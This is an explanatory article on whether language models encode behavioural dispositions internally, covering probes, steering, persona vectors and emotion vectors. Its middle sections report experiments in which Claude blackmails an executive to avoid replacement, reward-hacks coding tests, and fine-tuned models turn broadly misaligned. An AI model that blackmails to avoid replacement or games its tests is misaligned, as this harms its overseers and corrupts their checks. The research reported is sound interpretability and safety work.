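# Whether and how language models encode behavioural dispositions internally

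## What a behavioural disposition is, and what it would mean for a model to encode one

A behavioural disposition is a tendency to act in a certain way under certain conditions. Large language models show many of them. One model flatters its users more than another, or refuses requests that another fulfils, and most current models sometimes stop to correct their own work. Psychologists study people's dispositions through questionnaires and observation. With language models, researchers who have the weights can also read and alter every number the model computes. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally, try to determine whether a model's tendencies have identifiable counterparts among those numbers or show only in the text it writes.

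When a model corrects itself, the transcript alone doesn't show what caused the correction. For example, a model might add 47 and 38 and write 75, then write "Wait, let me check that", add the numbers again and give 85. An internal state may have represented that 75 was wrong and caused both the word "Wait" and the second attempt. Or the model may not have represented the error at all. "Wait" often follows a line of arithmetic in the text the model learned from, and once the model had written it, a recalculation was the most likely continuation. The model might also have reached 85 without the remark.

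Reflective wording and correction can also occur separately. In *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training*, Essential AI (2025) gave partly trained models worked solutions with planted errors, usually followed by the word "Wait,". One model objected that 42.6 is not a whole number and restarted the problem. This is explicit reflection, which the paper defines as writing that recognises and addresses a mistake, whether or not the final answer is right. In implicit reflection, the model reaches the right answer despite the planted error, without commenting on it. This definition is generous, since a model that ignored the faulty solution and solved the problem from scratch would also meet it. Still, models recovered from some planted errors without the "Wait," prompt, so a lack of reflective wording does not show that a model failed to correct a mistake.

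### Dispositions, manifestations and causal bases

Philosophers have worked out the concept of a disposition using objects simpler than language models. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Dispositions* (2006) begins from a simple conditional analysis: an object is disposed to do M in condition C if and only if it would do M if C were the case. A fragile glass would break if struck. Breaking is the manifestation of its fragility, but the glass is fragile even if it never breaks. Likewise, a model may still have a tendency to correct its arithmetic while it is writing a poem and has no arithmetic to correct.

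The glass also has a microstructure that, together with the blow, causes it to break. Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, calls such a property the causal basis of the disposition, and notes that different fragile things may have different bases. Philosophers disagree about whether fragility is identical to its basis or is the distinct property of having some suitable basis. Lewis's definition leaves this open. It says that a thing is disposed to give a response to a stimulus if it has some intrinsic property that, together with the stimulus, would cause the response if the thing kept the property for long enough.

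In a language model the weights, meaning the numbers that training sets and that stay fixed afterwards, play the part of the microstructure. In this thin sense every stable tendency of a model has an internal basis, because the weights and the preceding text together settle the probability of each next word. A claim that a model *encodes* a disposition ought to mean more than that. It should mean that the behaviour depends on something small enough to find and name, such as a pattern that recurs in the model's internal state whenever the tendency is at work. (On some philosophical accounts a disposition is nothing but a pattern of behaviour, and then no such thing need exist.)

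The simple conditional analysis fails in cases that philosophers call masking, where the stimulus occurs and the causal basis is present, but something else blocks the response. A fragile glass wrapped in packing material will not break when struck, but it is still fragile. An antidote masks a poison in the same way. An instruction never to comment on its own work could mask a model's tendency to write "Wait", and a tester who saw only the resulting transcripts would wrongly conclude that the tendency was gone.

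The opposite error is to attribute a disposition to something that lacks it. In the encyclopedia's example, a styrofoam dish makes a distinctive sound when struck, and a man who hates styrofoam tears the dish apart whenever he hears it. The dish would break if struck, but it is not fragile, because the man's reaction only mimics fragility. Questionnaires can lead to a related mistake, because a model's answers can follow a regular pattern that comes from the format. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) gives the standard example from human testing, acquiescence, which is a tendency to endorse one end of the scale whatever the item asks.

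The philosophers Manley and Wasserman propose a refinement, described in the encyclopedia, on which a thing has a disposition if it would give the response in a suitable proportion of the relevant cases. This suits language models especially well because a model usually picks each word at random according to computed probabilities, so the same prompt can produce a correction on one run and none on the next. The proposal makes dispositions a matter of degree, and it allows a thing to keep a disposition even if something masks the response in a few cases. It leaves open which cases are relevant and how to weight them (see the discussion of contexts below).

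### What there is inside a model to look at

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a list of numbers. The list passes through a series of layers. Each layer computes a result from the token's current list and information from earlier tokens, then adds that result to the list. Researchers call this continually updated list the residual stream, and they call its value for one token at one layer an activation. After the last layer, the model converts the final activation into probabilities for the next token, picks a token, adds it to the text and begins again. Everything the model writes therefore becomes part of its input, which is why the word "Wait" could itself cause a check.

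An activation lasts for one token of one run, so a disposition that persists while the model is doing something else must, strictly speaking, be in the weights. Activations can show the state through which the disposition operates on a given occasion.

Developers first train a base model to predict the next token across a large body of text, then train it further to be an assistant that follows instructions and answers consistently. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) describes this further training as pushing the model to act like a character with human-like characteristics. For a reasoning model, developers add training that rewards correct final answers after long written reasoning. A model may acquire a tendency at any of these stages. Essential AI's models had been through only part of the first, so they had picked up their habit of objecting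 with "Wait" from ordinary text prediction.

### The basic tools

Most of the methods assume that a model represents a property as a direction in the space of its activations. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that compares such methods, gives the usual formulas. They are easiest to follow with an invented model whose activations each consist of two numbers. In this example, a researcher records the activation after each of four sums and notes whether the model then checks its work.

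| Activation *h* | Does the model check? | Projection on the direction |
|---|---|---|
| (7, 1) | yes | 5.0 |
| (1, 9) | yes | 7.8 |
| (2, 0) | no | 1.2 |
| (0, 2) | no | 1.6 |

Neither number separates the cases alone: in both positions a 1 goes with checking and a 2 without. The difference of means finds a combination that does,

$$v = \text{mean}(h \text{ with the property}) - \text{mean}(h \text{ without it}),$$

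which here is (4, 5) − (1, 1) = (3, 4). Dividing by its length, 5, gives the unit vector $\hat v$ = (0.6, 0.8). The projection of an activation on this direction is the dot product $h \cdot \hat v$; for (7, 1) that is 7 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 5.0. The checking cases now all score higher than the others.

A linear probe turns such a score into a prediction. It computes $p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$, where σ maps any number to between 0 and 1, and training chooses *w* and *b* to fit labelled examples. For simplicity, let *w* be $\hat v$ and *b* be −3.9, which puts the boundary halfway between the two groups' average projections. For a fifth sum, *h* is (2, 1). Its projection is 2.0, so the probe gives a 13% chance of a check.

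Steering changes the activation while the model runs:

$$h' = h + \alpha v.$$

With α = 1, the fifth activation moves from (2, 1) to (5, 5), its projection rises to 7.0, and the probe's estimate rises to 96%. The algebra guarantees that the estimate rises, so the rise isn't evidence of anything. The experimenter wants to know whether the model now goes back and checks the sum.

Ablation removes the direction:

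$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat v)\,\hat v.$$

Removing $\hat v$ from (7, 1) subtracts (3, 4) and leaves (4, −3), whose projection onto $\hat v$ is zero. If the model used that direction to decide whether to check, it should become less likely to check. A proper experiment also removes an unrelated direction. Removing (0.8, −0.6), which is perpendicular to $\hat v$, turns (7, 1) into (3, 4) and leaves the projection onto $\hat v$ at 5.0, so the model should still check.

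Ablating a direction can only remove a behaviour that the model already shows. In one experiment, *The Pain Axis* (2026) removed a direction that produced expressions of distress when added, but the models showed no distress on neutral prompts to begin with. If nothing visible changes in such a case, the direction may have been inactive, or its effects may already have been masked.

The sparse autoencoder, or SAE, does not start from a property that the researcher has chosen. It is a second network which learns to rewrite each activation as a sum,

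$$h \approx b + f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + \dots,$$

with many thousands of learned directions $d_i$ available and nearly all the strengths $f_i$ at zero for any one activation. Each direction with its strength is a feature. Researchers then label features, often automatically, by looking at the text on which they are active, and can steer with them or ablate them like any other direction. How well this works is in dispute. Wu and colleagues found SAEs uncompetitive with simpler methods, both for detecting concepts and for steering; *Steering LLMs?* (2026), a reply that uses the same benchmark, reports that they can outperform simple baselines.

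### The tools on a real habit

*From Behavior to Mechanism* (Jalal-Kamali, 2026) uses every method above except the autoencoder to study a harmless habit of Llama-3.3-70B, Meta's open-weight model. The model asked a clarifying question instead of answering on 42 of 100 prompts that requested something slightly off in tone or emphasis, like a cheerful reply to a grieving friend.

Jalal-Kamali recorded Llama's activation, a vector of 8,192 numbers, at the last token of each prompt, before Llama had written anything. A probe on this activation predicted how Llama would respond with a balanced accuracy of up to 0.87, where guessing gives 0.5. But a probe on a far smaller model, which had not produced the responses, reached 0.72 on the same prompts. The first probe was evidently detecting, in large part, the ambiguity of the request, which any competent model would represent. The difference in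 accuracy between the probes may reflect Llama's own disposition, though Jalal-Kamali acknowledges that part of it could arise because the larger model represents the prompt in more detail.

The interventions are stronger evidence. Jalal-Kamali computed the difference-of-means direction at layer 40 of 80 on half the prompts and steered with it on the other half. As the steering strength went from −12 to +12, the share of clarifying questions rose at every step: 0, 4, 16, 40, 50, 60 and 86%. The typical activation at that layer has a length of about 12, so the strongest steering was about as large as the activation itself, and the 86% is better evidence of what the direction can do than of what it ordinarily does. Ablation is a better test of its ordinary role. Removing the direction at every layer cut the clarifying questions from 21 of 50 to 9, and from 23 to 5 when the halves swapped roles.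 Removing a random direction left the counts at 19 and 23.

### Four claims that people run together

Someone who reports that a model "has" self-correction or flattery inside it may be making any of four claims, and evidence for one may have no bearing on the others.

1. The model represents the concept of the behaviour. Its activations differ when the text is about somebody checking a sum, whoever that is, and a novel about an accountant would do. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, found representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model. As Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, points out, the directions for the current speaker's emotion overlap with directions taken from third-person stories. Such a direction could be active because the model is reading about fear, and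 finding it is no proof of a fearful tendency.

2. The model's state predicts its own coming behaviour. This requires a reading taken before the behaviour begins, and some way of subtracting what the prompt alone gives away. Jalal-Kamali's small-model comparison is an attempt at that subtraction.

3. The state causes the behaviour. A readable state need not do so: in Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, could read whether a gain or loss in a story was settled or still open, yet steering along that direction left the median bet where it was. Even a successful ablation has a limit, which the theoretical paper *Causal Abstraction* (2023) spells out: it can establish that a model uses a concept without telling anyone how.

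4. The same state does this across contexts. Jalal-Kamali's two directions, one from each half of the prompts, were much alike (a cosine similarity of 0.82, where 1 means identical), but all 100 prompts were of one kind. Zare judges that the emotion results, too, have yet to show one way of reading the state that works across subject domains. Behaviour itself gives reason for care here. *EigenBench* (2025) crossed five models with five persona prompts, such as "utilitarian" and "empathetic", and scored the combinations from the models' judgements of one another's answers. The persona prompt explained 79% of the variance in the scores and the underlying model 21%. Something of the model does persist from one persona to the next, but less than talk of "the model's" dispositions suggests.

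The four views in the following sections disagree about these claims. Researchers who treat traits as directions that drive behaviour accept all of the claims for at least some traits. Those who assign dispositions to a character the model plays accept the last claim only while the model keeps to the same character. Others accept that one can steer a model along a direction but deny that any single state produces the behaviour across cases. The fourth view, that reflective language is a learned style, is narrower and concerns the opening example. On this view, a state may well predict and even cause the word "Wait" without the model checking anything.

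## The view that traits are directions that drive behaviour

On this view, a trait such as flattery corresponds to a direction in the model's activation space. Researchers can compute this direction from examples, measure it while the model runs, and add or subtract it to change what the model does. Those who hold the view claim that the direction is an identifiable cause of the behaviour, though not the whole cause, and that it keeps working on prompts that weren't used to find it. In an early case recounted by Sofroniew and colleagues, Arditi and colleagues traced refusal to a single direction in 2024.

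### From a description to a vector

Many studies of traits use a method that Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025). The researcher supplies a trait's name and a plain-language description, and an automated pipeline returns a trait vector, which Chen and colleagues call a persona vector. *Toward Steering LLM Personality*, an explainer from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives examples of the prompts, and *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the quantities.

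1. The researcher describes the trait. Evil, for example, is behaviour that reflects a clear intent to harm others.
2. A language model, here Claude 3.7 Sonnet, writes five pairs of opposed system prompts. (A system prompt is a standing instruction that precedes a conversation.) One pair might be "You are an evil AI" and "You are a helpful AI". Claude also writes a scoring rubric and 40 questions that leave room for the trait without asking for it, such as one about how to treat animals. Half of the questions serve for extraction and half for later tests.
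3. The model under study answers each extraction question ten times under each prompt. With 5 prompts and 20 questions, that makes 1,000 answers on each side.
4. A judge model scores every answer from 0 to 100 for the trait, and the pipeline drops answers that don't match their prompt. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026), which uses the method to study altruism, sets the cut-off at 50.
5. For each remaining answer, the pipeline averages the model's activations over all the answer's tokens. It then takes the difference of means between the two sides, separately at every layer.
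6. The researcher picks the layer to use.

Whatever the two sides have in common, such as the questions and the language, largely cancels in the subtraction.

The filter in step 4 matters because models don't always answer in character. Kocielnik and colleagues left it out of a simplified version, and their average for a risk-seeking character included answers in which OLMo-3-7B began by explaining that an AI has no free time. The choice of layer is less fixed. Chen's team found layers from the middle of the model onwards most effective for steering. For Qwen 2.5-7B, *Persona Vectors in Games* uses layer 20 of 28, as does *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026), while *Persona Matters* (2026) uses the layer about halfway through each model.

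The model that writes the prompts seems to matter little. *PERSONA* (2026) steered Llama-3-8B with vectors built from prompts by three Qwen models of different sizes. Scores on a personality benchmark ranged from 8.93 with the smallest prompt writer to 9.28 with the largest, compared with 8.39 for instructing Llama without steering.

A more serious worry is that every answer showing the trait comes from a model that has just been told to show it, so the vector might partly represent obedience to that instruction. The main test is therefore what the vector does in other settings.

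### Tests on Qwen and Llama

Chen and colleagues tested their vectors on two small open-weight assistants, Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, focusing on the traits evil, sycophancy and hallucination. Adding the evil vector made the models talk about unethical acts. The sycophancy vector made them flatter the user, and the hallucination vector made them invent facts.

*Steer Like the LLM* (2026) later measured this kind of steering in the same two models, averaging scores over the persona-vector traits. A constant difference-of-means vector gave a trait score of 74.8 in Qwen and 49.8 in Llama when the steering strength was set to keep coherence at 80. These scores fell to 34.8 and 30.2 when the steered text had to be as coherent as text from a model that was only given an instruction. At a coherence of 80, a method that imitates the internal effect of prompting reached 87.2 and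 99.1. The constant vector therefore induces the traits but captures only part of what an instruction does inside the model.

The vectors can also help predict a response before it begins. Chen and colleagues wrote system prompts that ranged from discouraging a trait to encouraging it, and measured the projection onto the trait's vector at the last token of the prompt. The higher the projection, the more of the trait appeared in the response. This is a fairly easy prediction, because some of the prompts openly encouraged the trait and a person who read them could have made much the same one. Jalal-Kamali's comparison with a smaller model would be useful here, because it estimates how much can be predicted from the prompt alone.

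Fine-tuning, meaning further training on a smaller set of examples, provides a better test because the user's prompt can stay the same while the model changes. After training on one of the team's datasets, which contained maths problems with mistaken answers, the models showed evil, sycophancy and hallucination, traits largely unrelated to maths. *Persona vectors*, the team's forum summary under the same title, reports that intended and unintended personality changes after fine-tuning correlate strongly with shifts along the matching vectors.

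A correlation of this kind could arise even if the vector tracked the trait without influencing it, so the team also intervened. Subtracting the vector after fine-tuning reduced the trait, but it also lowered scores on MMLU, a common test of general knowledge. They then added the vector during fine-tuning and removed it afterwards. If the added vector already supplies the shift needed to fit the bad examples, training has to change the weights less, and removing the vector removes that shift. The models kept most of their good behaviour, with little or no loss on MMLU. This is the best evidence in the study that fine-tuning alters a trait through this direction, or something closely aligned with it.

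The same reasoning lets researchers screen training data before they use it. For each example, they compare the answer in the dataset with the answer the model would have given anyway:

$$\Delta P = \text{mean}\big[(\bar h_{\text{dataset answer}} - \bar h_{\text{model's own answer}})\cdot \hat v\big].$$

Here $\bar h$ is the average activation over an answer and $\hat v$ is the persona vector at unit length. The result is called the projection difference. Suppose a flattering answer in the dataset has a projection of 3.0 on the sycophancy vector. If the model's own answer has a projection of 2.9, training on the example should change little. If it has a projection of 0.5, the example pushes the model towards flattery. Across the team's datasets, models trained on data with a higher projection difference tended to show more of the trait afterwards.

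Chen and colleagues repeated the exercise on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large collection of real conversations with chatbots. Training on the examples with the highest projection differences produced more of the trait than training on random ones, even after a language model had removed the examples that openly showed the trait. Some of these examples were not obvious to a human reader. Requests for romantic role-play had high values for sycophancy, and answers to vague questions encouraged hallucination.

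The authors say they do not know why this works. They extract a vector from text that already shows a trait, yet the vector affects text the model has yet to write. They suspect that a persona, once active, persists for many tokens, so its recent expression predicts its expression in the near future. They also ask whether some traits are harder to reach with linear methods. Extraction can fail. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) applied the method to 53 traits but got no evil answers from OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b because the model refused to write any. But a vector from a fine-tuned variant worked in the original model, so the failed extraction was not evidence that the direction was missing.

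### Emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Sofroniew and colleagues applied the idea to a frontier model and to behaviour with higher stakes. They listed 171 words for emotions and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each, 12 on each of 100 topics, in which a character feels that emotion. For each emotion, they averaged the activations within each story from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent, and then averaged across the stories. They then subtracted the mean across emotions.

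To remove noise, the team also recorded activations on emotionally neutral transcripts, found the directions that accounted for half of the variance in those activations, and projected these directions out of the emotion vectors. Most of the results come from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.

The vectors activate where one would expect, including in some places where no emotional word appears. In one test, a user reports having taken Tylenol and asks for help getting more. Changing only the dose, from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, raised the activation of the "terrified" vector in the later layers, although the user felt great in both messages. In another test, the team measured activations at the colon after the word "Assistant", the last token before Claude's response. Across only eight prompts, these correlated at 0.87 with activations over the response, compared with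 0.59 for activations at the end of the user's message.

*World Properties without World Models* (2026) repeated the story method with static word vectors, which assign each word a fixed list of numbers whatever the context. Averages of these vectors also distinguished the emotions, even on new topics and when the stories weren't allowed to name the emotion. A story about a desperate man contains many words that tend to occur near "desperate" in ordinary text. Success at classifying stories therefore doesn't show that a model represents emotions in any richer sense than word associations. The Tylenol result is harder to explain this way, and the objection doesn't apply to the steering experiments.

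The first of those concerned preferences. The team asked Claude to choose between pairs drawn from 64 activities and turned the choices into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. They then steered with an emotion vector on the text describing half of the activities. The "blissful" vector raised the steered activities by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. Across 35 vectors, the correlation between vector and preference that the team had measured beforehand, without steering, predicted the size of the steering effect (r = 0.85).

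The blackmail test puts Claude in the role of Alex, an AI system handling a company's email. Alex learns that it will be replaced and that the executive in charge of the change is having an affair. The team used an earlier snapshot of the model because the final version recognised the scenario as a test so often that it didn't blackmail anyone. They also gave Claude coding tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass, to see whether it would reward hack, which means passing the tests without doing what the task intends. In one task, Claude had to sum long lists faster than Python can. The numbers in the test lists were evenly spaced, so a program could pass by inspecting a few entries and applying a formula.

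The table gives results at a steering strength of 0.05, meaning the added vector was a twentieth as long as a typical activation.

| Steering | Blackmail, replacement scenario | Reward hacking, list-sum task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% | 100% |

Across all seven coding tasks, reward hacking rose from about 5% to about 70% as the strength of the "desperate" vector increased from −0.1 to +0.1. Increasing the "calm" vector over the same range reduced it from about 65% to about 10%. These effects are large for such weak steering. Jalal-Kamali's strongest steering, by comparison, was about as large as the activation itself.

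The other emotions show that the vectors do more than set a good or bad mood. Steering towards either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail. Steering towards anger raised the blackmail rate at first, but the rate fell again at higher strengths because Claude exposed the affair to the whole company, giving up its leverage. Readers need the transcripts as well as the percentages to see that the behaviour got worse as the blackmail rate fell.

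The transcripts also show that an internal change can alter what the model does without visibly affecting how it writes. When the team steered Claude towards "desperate" on the list-sum task, it hacked the tests in composed, methodical prose. When they steered it away from "calm", however, it wrote in capitals and interrupted itself.

Sofroniew and colleagues found that the vectors track the emotion relevant to the upcoming text, and they found no lasting mood behind them. A classifier they trained to detect such a mood beat chance on the kinds of dialogue it was trained on, but on ordinary documents it responded most strongly to passages with little discernible emotion. The model may instead draw on emotional content in earlier tokens when it is relevant. The "desperate" vector thus marks a passing state rather than a standing tendency. The researchers also caution that blackmail and reward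 hacking presumably involve many other representations, and that the results do not imply that Claude feels anything.

One of their observations concerns self-correction. In transcripts from Claude's training, the "unsettled" vector was active where the model checked and rechecked an answer at length. The team didn't test whether the vector caused the checking. (Other researchers have looked for directions specific to self-reflection; see the section on what triggers self-correction.)

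### Persona features and emergent misalignment

Finding a persona vector starts with naming a trait. OpenAI's researchers started instead with a change in behaviour that needed explaining: emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad example makes it misbehave broadly. Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025, when they trained GPT-4o on insecure code and it gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced the same effect with bad advice on health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. When a user asked for ways to make money quickly, their model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank.

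To find out what had changed inside the model, they trained a sparse autoencoder on activations from GPT-4o's middle layer, which gave them 2.1 million features. They ran 44 prompts that might elicit misbehaviour through the model before and after fine-tuning, and ranked the features by how much their average activation had risen. They then steered the original GPT-4o with each of the top 1,000. Ten features produced the most misalignment while keeping incoherent answers to 10% or less. Subtracting the same features from the misaligned models suppressed their misbehaviour.

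The researchers worked out what the features represented only after this, by reading the texts on which each was most active. The strongest, number 10, was active on the speech of morally questionable characters and on jailbreaks in which the user tells a model to adopt a persona. The team named it the "toxic persona" feature. Several others were active on sarcastic text, including long satirical passages of terrible advice.

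This may explain why fine-tuning a model on bad advice can also make it misbehave in other ways. During pretraining, a model learns to imitate many characters, including villains. Fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens whatever makes such advice more likely, which can include an existing villain, and the villain's other behaviours then become more likely too. Misaligned reasoning models referred to a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning, which gives some support to this account.

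The change in the "toxic persona" feature's activation also separated every misaligned model from every aligned one in the study. When the team mixed bad examples into good data, its activation rose substantially with only 5% bad examples, while the misalignment tests still gave 0%. Those tests detected misbehaviour only at 25% bad examples for health advice and 75% for code. This is about the most direct evidence available on whether a disposition can exist inside a model before it shows in behaviour, although it depends on how sensitive the behavioural tests were.

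Reversing the effect took very little retraining. After 35 steps of four examples each, a model trained on insecure code scored 0.1% on misalignment when retrained on secure code and 0.5% when retrained on good health advice. But the model retrained on health advice remained more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. On a broader set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour hadn't fully returned to their original levels after 180 steps.

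The results don't support a single direction for being bad, and "compact" here means perhaps ten features out of 2.1 million. Steering with the "toxic persona" feature made the model recommend more illegal acts but did not increase factual errors, whereas steering with one of the sarcasm features did. Different training sets produced different mixtures of misbehaviour, none of which matched the effect of any one feature.

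Wang and colleagues also describe their case as relatively easy. They already knew which misbehaviour to look for, a grader could easily spot it, and the fine-tuning was brief enough that most of the model's representations should have stayed the same. They say they have a limited understanding of how the features produce particular behaviours.

Researchers outside OpenAI have since replicated the main finding in four open-weight models. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports that misalignment training strengthened features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm and deception, and weakened features for the assistant's identity. Steering with individual features made aligned models misbehave in up to 62% of cases and returned misaligned models to near their original rates of misbehaviour. The team also searched a million web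 documents for the sources of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

### How early the directions form

If traits come from characters in the training text, their directions should exist before anyone trains the model as an assistant. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) tested this in OLMo-3-7B, whose developers have published copies saved at many points in its training. Base models don't reliably follow system prompts, so the researchers wrote a description of a character named Alex, who means to do harm, and had the model continue the text.

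Usable vectors appeared after about 0.22% of pretraining. Vectors from copies of the model saved very early in pretraining could still steer the finished assistant, even though the earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the vector at the end of pretraining. Evil reached full strength early, while humour had barely emerged by the end. A later training stage, which taught the model to favour some answers over others, weakened the steering effect for evil and sycophancy without removing it. The pattern was similar in a second model, Apertus-8B.

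This is good evidence that the directions are a stable part of the model, not a by-product of the prompts Chen and colleagues used. A direction computed from a story about Alex can make an assistant behave badly, so a persona vector must represent a trait that any character could have. Nearly every model will have an "evil" direction, just as nearly every novelist can write a villain. Whether a given model *is* disposed to evil depends on how readily that direction becomes active when the model speaks as itself. The projections before a response and the shifts during fine-tuning measure this.

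### From written answers to actions

Taken at face value, these studies show that some directions predict behaviour and that changing them changes behaviour, in the models and tasks the researchers tried. It is less certain how far the influence of any one direction extends. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* reports that the vector for a trait such as assertiveness differs with the persona the model has adopted, which the next section discusses.

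What a model says may also differ from what it does, so a model that talks like a risk-taker may still play cautiously. Chen and colleagues measured traits in conversation, where a judge scored what the models wrote. Kocielnik and colleagues tested for this difference in four open-weight models, including the two that Chen's team had used. They steered each model while it filled in questionnaires about risk and while it played two games. In one game, a player can win more by turning over another card, and in the other by pumping a balloon further, but each extra card or pump risks a loss.

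Vectors built from descriptions of traits, including a simplified persona vector, had a clear effect in 31 of 40 comparisons on the questionnaires but in none of the 40 comparisons in the games. Vectors built from the models' own choices in a game changed behaviour in all 16 comparisons but had weak, inconsistent effects on the questionnaires. They kept only 7% of their effect when the researchers tried them on the other game.

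This result isn't a direct failure of the original method, because the simplified version lacked the judge's filter. It also doesn't generalise to every direction that comes from text. The "desperate" vector came from short stories, and it changed whether Claude sent a threatening email and whether it cheated on a programming task. The difference may be because risk-taking in small models is a hard case or because desperation in Claude is an easy one. Given the evidence so far, a researcher who finds a direction for a trait has to test whether it changes the model's actions before claiming that it drives them.

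## The view that dispositions belong to a character the model plays

One view is that a language model learns many characters from its training text, and the assistant is one of them. This would explain why the vector that Moskvoretskii and colleagues took from a story about Alex also worked in a finished assistant. On this view, a trait such as flattery belongs to the character being played, as jealousy belongs to Othello and not to the actor. The same network can write lines for a flatterer or a blunt critic, so nobody can say how strongly it is disposed to flatter without specifying the character.

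Supporters of this view accept the findings on trait vectors and steering, and count many of the results in the previous section as evidence for it. They also propose an explanation of where traits come from and when they should change.

### The persona selection model

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) gave the view its present name in *The Persona Selection Model*, though they don't claim the idea is new. Their account has two premises. The first is that a network can only predict text well if it can predict what the people in the text will do, so it learns to simulate them. In their example, Linda asks her ex-colleague David for a reference, unaware that he wants the same job. The base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5 continues the story by having David give her a lukewarm one. To write that, the model needs some representation of what David wants and what Linda doesn't know.

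The second premise is that later training refines one such character, the Assistant, and that users mostly interact with it. Marks and colleagues are willing to attribute beliefs and goals to the Assistant, as readers do to characters in a novel. They are more hesitant to attribute them to the network that generates the Assistant's text.

Together the premises give a rule for predicting the effects of training. Given an input *x* and an answer *y*, ask what sort of character would reply to *x* with *y*. Training on the pair should make the Assistant more like that character. In its strictest form, the rule treats each training example as evidence in Bayes's theorem:

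$$P(\text{character} \mid x, y) \propto P(y \mid x, \text{character}) \times P(\text{character}).$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the network gives 98% probability to the Assistant being a conscientious programmer, who leaves a security hole in 1% of programs, and 2% to its being a saboteur, who does so in half of them. One example of insecure code raises the saboteur's probability to about 51%, because 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01 is slightly more than 0.98 × 0.01 = 0.0098. Saboteurs also lie and make threats, which would explain emergent misalignment. But if the user had asked for insecure code, either character would have written it, and the saboteur's probability would have stayed near 2%. This fits the results of inoculation prompting, in which developers keep the bad examples but add a request for them to the prompt. Models trained this way no longer become broadly misaligned.

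The behavioural evidence for this view is uneven. Claude Sonnet 4.5, asked why humans crave sugar, wrote about "our ancestors", and assistants sometimes describe themselves as "taking another look" at code. A human-like character would write this, but so would a network that had picked up common phrasing. The evidence from Claude Opus 4 is better. Researchers wrote the start of its reasoning, a remark about hiding a secret goal, and the model continued by giving that goal as making paperclips, a stock goal of misaligned AIs in writing about AI takeover. Claude's later training seems unlikely to have rewarded that goal, so it very probably came from what the network had read about AIs.

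Sparse autoencoders trained on a base model usually still work on the assistant made from it. In one comparison that Marks and colleagues cite, fewer than 1% of features were specific to the assistant. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) showed that probes detect emotion as accurately in base models as in instruction-tuned ones. Marks and colleagues caution that if old features are easier to interpret than new ones, researchers will overestimate how much the assistant reuses from the base model.

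*Story Imprinting* (2026) describes a more direct test, in which researchers trained models on stories with pairs of characters who reacted differently to a trigger. One character in each pair was more like an AI assistant than the other. The resulting assistant behaved like the more assistant-like character, even when the trigger came in the first message. If training simply made every behaviour in the stories more likely, the other character should have had as much influence. The effect also extended to personas set up by a prompt. Marks and colleagues make a related prediction about stories of admirable AIs, and they want developers to add such stories to the training text.

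Some behaviour doesn't seem to fit any character. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed the sum in its reasoning, told the user that it was incorrect, then apologised and said that it was correct after all. The apology reads like a careful person correcting a mistake, but the reasoning contained no mistake. Marks and colleagues guess that the behaviour came from the network combining two beliefs about the Assistant: that it answers "No" to such questions and that it is knowledgeable. They may be right, but a theory that can explain any odd behaviour as the network playing its character badly is difficult to refute.

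Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a shorter statement of the theory, expresses confidence that the theory captures an important part of how current assistants behave, but less confidence that it is complete or will hold as developers do more training after the first stage. Marks and colleagues describe a range of possibilities. At one extreme, the network is like an operating system on which characters run, and every goal belongs to a character. At the other, the network is a "shoggoth", an alien creature with goals of its own that wears the Assistant as a mask.

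An intermediate view includes a router, a simple mechanism that chooses which character speaks. If developers train a model to deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics, it might learn to play Alice, who knows the results and lies. Or it might switch to Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020 and who truthfully says he doesn't know. In the second case, the disposition to conceal the results belongs to the network, since no character is dishonest, and a probe trained on lying characters would presumably not detect it.

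### The Assistant Axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) tried to locate the Assistant among a model's other characters. They studied three open-weight models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, using 275 character archetypes such as editor, gamer, ghost and hive.

Each model answered 240 questions under each of five system prompts per role, for a total of 1,200 answers per role. A judge model classified each answer as full role-play, partial role-play (the model took on some of the role but still called itself an AI) or neither, and the team discarded the answers in the last group. They then averaged the middle-layer activations over the tokens of the remaining answers, treating full and partial role-play separately, so one role could yield two vectors. This produced between 377 and 463 vectors per model.

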